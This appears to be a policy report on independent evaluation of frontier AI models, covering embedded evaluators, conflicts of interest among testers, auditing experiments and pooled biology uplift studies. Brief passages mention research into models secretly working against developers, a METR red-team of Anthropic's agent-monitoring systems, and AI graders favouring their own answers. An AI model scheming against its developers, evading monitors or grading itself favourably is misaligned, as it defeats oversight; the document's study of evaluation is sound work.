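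Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison helps explain METR's access but is misleading about its power. A bank can't send its examiners away over a report it dislikes, and their employer can punish the bank. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic by invitation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes safety testing more broadly as dependent on companies choosing to work with outsiders. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support these evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

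OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or internal use, so they are unlikely to repeat its biological evaluations.

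Apollo's terms for publishing are unusually detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it supports a conclusion, but may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned only from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

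Suppose an employee told Apollo that OpenAI had cut a test short to meet a launch date. To include this in its report, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as a log. This requirement reasonably protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep out of the report facts that insiders know but that are rarely written down.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. But he argued that the terms fell short of a pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made on 12 September to match Anthropic by giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. The November agreements offer access according to what each assessment needs. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, under which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz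 considered that plausible, but took OpenAI's silence about Altman's pledge as a sign that it was retreating from it.

Goodfire's work is the least like an independent evaluation, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought it looked like contract work. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator whose client might buy it has a much larger possible conflict of interest than one that hopes for another fee.

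Working inside a company doesn't make an evaluator competent. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, said in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are testing and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. An evaluator working inside Anthropic without a virologist could miss a weakness in a biological test that SecureBio would notice from outside.

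### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Evaluators who work inside a company also face the criticism that they become part of it. Torchbearer Community, a campaign group, argues that outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access, timing and the terms of confidentiality agreements, and overlap with them in culture and staff. The criticism applies to the whole field, but METR's relationship with Anthropic is an obvious target. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and six of its people now work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

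METR's funding rules partly address this concern, but its published work addresses it better. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered one part of the evidence, a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, very weak because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. In November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's warning thresholds.

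An organisation that simply wanted to please Anthropic would not have published these findings, but they don't rule out a milder bias. In the November review, METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, which was probably the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic. Friendly reviewers might criticise a company's reasoning freely and hesitate only when a finding would delay a product.

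Closeness would do more harm in a comparison between companies. If METR were equally friendly with every developer, it might make them all look somewhat too safe but would still rank them correctly. If it were closer to Anthropic than to Google or OpenAI, the ranking could be wrong too. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* shows that, for a report on four companies in early 2026, METR gave each one a private report and let it approve which non-public evidence could appear, but allowed none of them editorial control. Treating companies equally in this way reduces the danger, although it can't remove personal loyalties.

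### The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors

Financial auditing is a common model for independent AI evaluation. According to an article in Fortune (2026), METR, SecureBio, large audit firms and others already have much of the necessary expertise, but there is no system that requires and rewards its use. Requiring companies to hire an auditor may achieve little, however, if the company chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on this comes from factories in India.

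The state of Gujarat required some heavily polluting plants to commission yearly audits from private firms and send them to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for 233 plants, selected at random from 473. The other 240 kept the old system. The experiment lasted two years and changed several things at once:

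- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A separate team measured a random sample of the auditors' readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles such as soot and dust, but independent measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many were false. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. In response, the plants they audited reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

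Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the terms of the work mattered more than the auditors' character, so choosing evaluators with good reputations may not be enough.

The experiment can't show which change had the largest effect, because the treated plants received them all at once. The new fixed fee was also higher than many plants had been paying, so auditors could afford to do the work properly. The old system was far worse than anything known about biological evaluations of AI models. Many of its auditors were probably inventing numbers, whereas SecureBio and METR publish detailed methods under their own names. It would be wrong to expect an 80% improvement from the same reforms in AI.

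Random assignment would also be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, which had many audit firms. Very few organisations can run a serious biological evaluation, and several widely used tests belong to SecureBio. Re-checking is easier to copy. If an evaluator runs 20 tests on a model and reports three too favourably, a second team that repeats four of the 20, chosen at random, has about a 51% chance of including at least one of the three. The second team would again depend on the developer and the first evaluator, because it needs the same version of the model and the same tasks.

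### What the law counts as independent

Legal definitions of independence mostly concern the evaluator's relationship with the company it tests. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, an independent outside evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. It also needs relevant expertise and adequate information security. A developer that finds nobody qualified after a proper search may go ahead without one.

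This definition covers the conflict of interest of a contractor that needs its client's money, but not that of a competitor. OpenAI does not depend on Anthropic for money or management, so on a literal reading it could count as an independent evaluator of Claude. Anthropic's criteria on equity and dependence don't cover competitors either.

The 2025 text of California's SB 813 was broader. It would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and revoke the designation if a change compromised an organisation's independence from the AI industry. A rival developer could hardly meet that condition, so the bill did not need to mention competitors. A consulting company that earns much of its income from deploying AI might also struggle to meet it.

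The non-profits' rules are closer to California's approach than to the EU's. SecureBio lets no AI developer control its work, even one whose model it isn't testing, and METR's ban on donations covers employees of every frontier AI company. Either rule would stop a developer from paying an apparently neutral evaluator to attack a rival, which the EU's definition would not clearly prevent.

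## Rules that limit the conflict, and how to measure what remains

The funding rules that SecureBio and METR follow do little to limit a peer company's conflict of interest, because the company's stake comes from the market. The company can't give up that stake without leaving the business, but other rules can limit which rivals it tests, how it tests them and what it gains from the result.

### Choosing and paying the tester

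Under a recusal rule, anyone with a stake in a result takes no part in producing it. This works well for individuals, because a colleague can replace a team member who used to work for the tested company. Recusing an entire competing company removes its bias, but also its expertise and everything it would have found. For example, Reflection could not have compared Beam with Kimi K3, and the public would have no results from that trial.

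A narrower rule would bar a company from testing a rival's model while preparing to release a comparable one. Reflection and Meta would then have had to ask someone else to run their comparisons. But large developers release models so often that the ban might almost always apply to them.

Random assignment, one of the changes in the Gujarat experiment, stops the tested company from choosing a lenient tester. It also makes it harder for companies to trade favours. If four companies each get a random tester from the other three, any given pair will test each other in only one round out of nine, on average. The tester still has a stake in the result, however, because it competes with the company it tests.

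If a common fund pays the testers, they no longer depend on the tested company for their fee, although they still depend on it for access. The fund makes little difference when the tester is a peer company, which could gain far more from a rival's lost sales than from any fee. If developers supply the money, they share an interest in results that make the whole industry look safe, so someone else has to decide how to spend it.

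### Running the test

A rule requiring equal elicitation effort stops a tester from giving one model twelve attempts and another only one, but the rule needs to define effort. If a company spends equal hours on each model, it will still elicit better performance from its own, because its staff already know how that model works. A better rule would be to keep working on each model until more effort stops raising its score, and to publish how the score rose as effort increased.

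Testers can also use the set-up that the rival recommends, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. That worked in mathematics, where Z.ai wanted a high score. In a biological risk test the developer usually wants a low score, so it has no reason to reveal the prompt that makes its model most dangerous. The tester could instead ask for the set-up that works best on ordinary biology research, where the developer wants a high score, and reuse it for the risk test. Equal effort doesn't affect which tests the tester picks, how it marks the answers or what it publishes.

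Hiding which model wrote an answer reduces favouritism in marking, at least when people do the marking. It can't help with elicitation, because testers have to know which model they are working with to set it up properly. Markers can also recognise a model by its habits, such as the way it refuses, and removing the names did little to stop AI graders from favouring their own answers. For hiding the model's identity to work, a company would need one team to collect the answers and another to mark them.

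A neutral body could go further and run every company's tests on every company's models. Each developer would hand over its questions, tools and marking scheme, and the body would keep them from the other developers. The competitor would no longer control elicitation, marking or publication, but the evaluation would still use much of its expertise. Access would also be easier, since a developer would give the helpful-only version of its model to the neutral body instead of a rival.

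The companies would still choose which tests to submit. Company B could submit questions that its own model has learned to refuse, or that it knows company A's model answers. The neutral body can deal with the first problem by leaving B's test out when it scores B's model. The second is harder to prevent, but readers will notice if A's model does badly only on B's test. Any bias the neutral body has, such as a government institute's national interest, would also remain.

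### Disclosure alone

Disclosure is the cheapest rule and probably the easiest for companies to accept, but it leaves the tester's incentives in place and relies on readers to correct for them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that readers correct too little and that disclosure can make the advice itself worse.

In their experiment, students guessed the value of the coins in six jars. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" examined the jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For roughly half of the second group, the estimator also saw a bold note under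 the suggestion disclosing this incentive.

| What advisers earned money for | Did estimators know? | Average advice | Advice minus adviser's own estimate | Estimators' average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosing the conflict more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but their guesses moved only about $2.50 further from it, while the advice had risen by $4. These estimators also earned less and their advisers earned more, although both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

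Cain offers two explanations for why advisers exaggerate more. They may expect the estimator to discount what they write, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

One weakness of the experiment was that students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed estimators towards the right answer. A second experiment, with 261 people, used house prices, which participants judged better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, advisers with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and advisers with a disclosed conflict $255,000.

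Disclosure works better when advisers can refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked people to estimate the number of filled dots in a grid, with help from advisers who knew the answer. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure again backfired, raising the average overstatement from 29 dots to 92. In the next experiment, advisers could choose between pay for accuracy and pay for a high estimate. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted pay, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. Disclosure reduced the average overstatement from 62 dots to 8.

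This is a good reason to combine disclosure with recusal. An employee of a testing company can avoid having something to disclose by selling shares in the developer or declining to work on a test. A developer can't stop being a competitor, so its position is closer to that of the participants in the experiments where disclosure backfired. Disclosure probably backfires less with AI companies than with anonymous students, because companies have reputations to protect.

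Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers are less likely to suspect an honest tester who is unaware of being biased.

Disclosing a test's settings is much more useful than disclosing the tester's conflict of interest. A reader who knows that B counted refusals as wrong answers can try to correct the score, but one who knows only that B competes with A can't tell how many points to take off.

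### Separating a report from the reporter's own outcome

Research on impartial selection gives an exact condition for removing part of the conflict: a tester's report must not affect the tester's own outcome. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, studied groups that select some of their own members by vote, such as websites that link to one another and compete for the top search results. A selection rule meets the condition if, for every member i and any two sets of votes G and G′ that differ only in how i voted,

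u_i(G) = u_i(G′)

where u_i is member i's chance of selection. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, call an award rule impartial if nobody's message ever influences whether they win the prize themselves.

Meeting this condition can force a bad decision. Suppose a regulator must give one fast-track approval to either A or B, and the two companies have tested each other's models. Each reports that the other's model is safe, and the regulator's rule picks A. If B instead calls A's model dangerous, that report can't change B's own outcome, so A still gets the approval even though only B's model has been called safe. Alon and colleagues proved that every rule that meets the condition without a random element can fail this badly when it must select a fixed number of members, but not all of them.

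A regulator can avoid the problem by judging each model against a fixed threshold instead of ranking the models. B's report about A then affects only A's approval. If a ranking is unavoidable, Alon and colleagues suggest splitting the members into random groups and judging each group only by the other groups' votes.

For example, a government might have time to examine two of six models closely. It could split the developers into two groups of three, have each group test the other's models, and examine the most dangerous model from each group. A company's report would then have no effect on whether the government examines that company's model. However, the two most dangerous models will be in the same group 40% of the time, and the government will then miss one of them.

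The theory assumes that members care only about whether they themselves are selected. But a company also gains when its rival does badly, and no selection rule removes that motive. The condition also doesn't prevent two companies from agreeing to evaluate each other leniently. Alon and colleagues found that a rule no coalition could profitably manipulate would do hardly better than choosing at random.

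Marginal-risk clauses break the condition because they let a company relax its own safeguards after finding that a rival's are weaker, so its report on the rival changes what it has to do. The clause in OpenAI's policy would meet the condition if the company had to rely on measurements from a team with no model of its own. A clause that uses a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, also meets it.

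### Estimating the bias

Some bias will remain even with good rules, but its size can be estimated. Suppose that company B and a neutral team run the same test on A's model and on B's. A higher score means a more dangerous model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Tester | Score for A's model | Score for B's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company B | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| Neutral team | 52 | 54 | −2 |

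Bias = (B's score for A − B's score for B) − (neutral score for A − neutral score for B)

Bias = 12 − (−2) = 14 points

B finds its rival's model 12 points more dangerous than its own, while the neutral team finds the rival's model 2 points less dangerous than B's. If B's policy allows it to release any model that is no more dangerous than the rival's, B could release its model based on its own scores but not on the neutral team's.

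The formula compares differences because B may be a stricter tester overall. If B allows more attempts than before and this adds 6 points to both of its scores, they become 68 and 56, but the difference stays at 12 and the estimate at 14. Strictness cancels out only if it adds the same number of points to each score. If an unbiased B used methods that raised every score by 20%, and the neutral team measured 80 and 40, B would report 96 and 48, and the formula would show 8 points of bias that didn't exist.

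B's familiarity with its own model lowers the estimate of B's favouritism, because it raises that model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. If familiarity adds 5 points, B would have scored its own model at 45 without it, and the estimate would have been 19 instead of 14. An estimate of zero could therefore mean that B was fair, or that favouritism and familiarity cancelled out.

Unequal access can also hide some of the bias. If B has to test A's model with its refusals on and the neutral team doesn't, the score B gives it will be too low. B and the neutral team need the same versions of both models.

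The estimate is wrong if the neutral team is biased, because the formula measures B's bias minus the neutral team's. If the neutral team was too lenient with A and should have given it 57, B's bias is only 9 points. If the neutral team shared B's bias completely, the estimate would be zero and both teams' scores would be wrong. This could easily happen if an American company and an American institute both tested a Chinese model, so the neutral team should come from somewhere without the same interest.

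Chance also affects the bias estimate. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. If chance affected the four scores independently, the 95% margin on that estimate would be about 11 points either way, so a 14-point estimate would be just large enough to take seriously. With the 101 text-only questions that Meta used, the margin would be about 20 points, and a 14-point result could easily be due to chance. Giving both models the same questions should narrow these margins somewhat.

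Two companies that test both their own and each other's models can measure their combined bias without a neutral team. Suppose A scores its own model at 48 and B's at 57, a difference of −9. B's difference was 12, so the companies disagree by 21 points, which is the sum of each company's bias in its own favour. Without the neutral team's scores, each company could blame the other for the whole gap. With them, we can attribute 14 points to B and 7 to A.

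Nobody appears to have published all four scores for a biological test, and the tests that Meta and Reflection ran differed too much to provide them.

### A pooled laboratory study

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest existing example of pooled testing. It combined models from three competing companies in one experiment. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the study in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in Massachusetts.

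The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, and participants could switch between them or use several at once. The five tasks were based on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants could choose which tasks to attempt, but only those who had grown cells could go on to produce the virus.

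Only 4 people with AI models (5.2%) and 5 without them (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where it succeeded 68.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the group without them. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

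Because so few people finished, the main result is only weak evidence that the models didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is stronger evidence against a very large effect.

The Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the study. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design, but the funders had no authority over it. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also helped with the design or operations.

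An advisory board authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum had earlier described the board as independent and said its review would determine whether and when the results came out. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative among the board's ten members. Two seats are far from a majority, but it would have been easy to give funders no say in the decision to publish.

Participants mixed the companies' models freely, so the pooled main result couldn't make one company look safer than another, and no company had a reason to exaggerate the danger of a competitor's model. The companies still shared an interest in a reassuring result, a weakness that a common fund also has.

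Hong and colleagues took several precautions that limit the remaining bias. They registered the main measure in advance and hired an independent statistician to assign participants to groups. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. This concealment works better with cell samples than with written answers, whose style can reveal the group. The researchers lowered the success threshold for one task after the study ended, but before they knew who was in which group, so they could hardly have done it to favor one group.

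Other researchers have since corrected part of the analysis. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for assembling DNA. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most lacked manual skill. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded.

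Bad advice from the models therefore explains more of the failures than the original analysis suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes, so the original study's result is no reassurance about the models on sale today. SecureBio and RAND had both helped with that study, so they were not complete outsiders. Their correction still weakened the reassuring result, and because they had the participants' records, they didn't have to repeat eight weeks of laboratory work.

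A pooled study can also produce a much more alarming result if it uses different tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI and SecureBio, used several models and eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. Pooling prevents the companies from choosing settings that hurt each other, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

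It also can't show whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold, because nobody can separate that model's contribution from the others'. Active Site is committed to repeating its study, and the description of the *Active Site* research stream at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, mentions a new novice study in 2026.

### Comparing the three kinds of tester

Pooled studies are slow and expensive, so most repeat tests will still come from a single organisation or a small partnership. Institutes can work with independent evaluators. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) presents a test the institute built with SecureBio and published in October. The institute's chemical and biological team also shares findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, who can act on results that the public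 may never see.

| Tester | Skill | Access | Stake in the result | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer company | Excellent at elicitation, especially with its own models; some have biosecurity staff | Full for open-weight models; usually the customer's version of closed ones | Direct: sales, marginal-risk clauses, retaliation or favours | Can publish tests of public models, but may hide its methods; an exchange agreement can add limits |
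| Government institute | Good, with possible access to classified knowledge; a small budget can limit elicitation | Often includes versions with reduced or no safeguards, by voluntary agreement | Small between domestic companies in normal times; larger when it tests foreign models | Officials can delay or withhold reports |
| Independent evaluator | Varies widely; SecureBio is strong in biology, but few others are | Can include versions without safeguards, if the developer agrees | Future fees or access, which encourage leniency | Often controls its own text, but developers can require some redactions |
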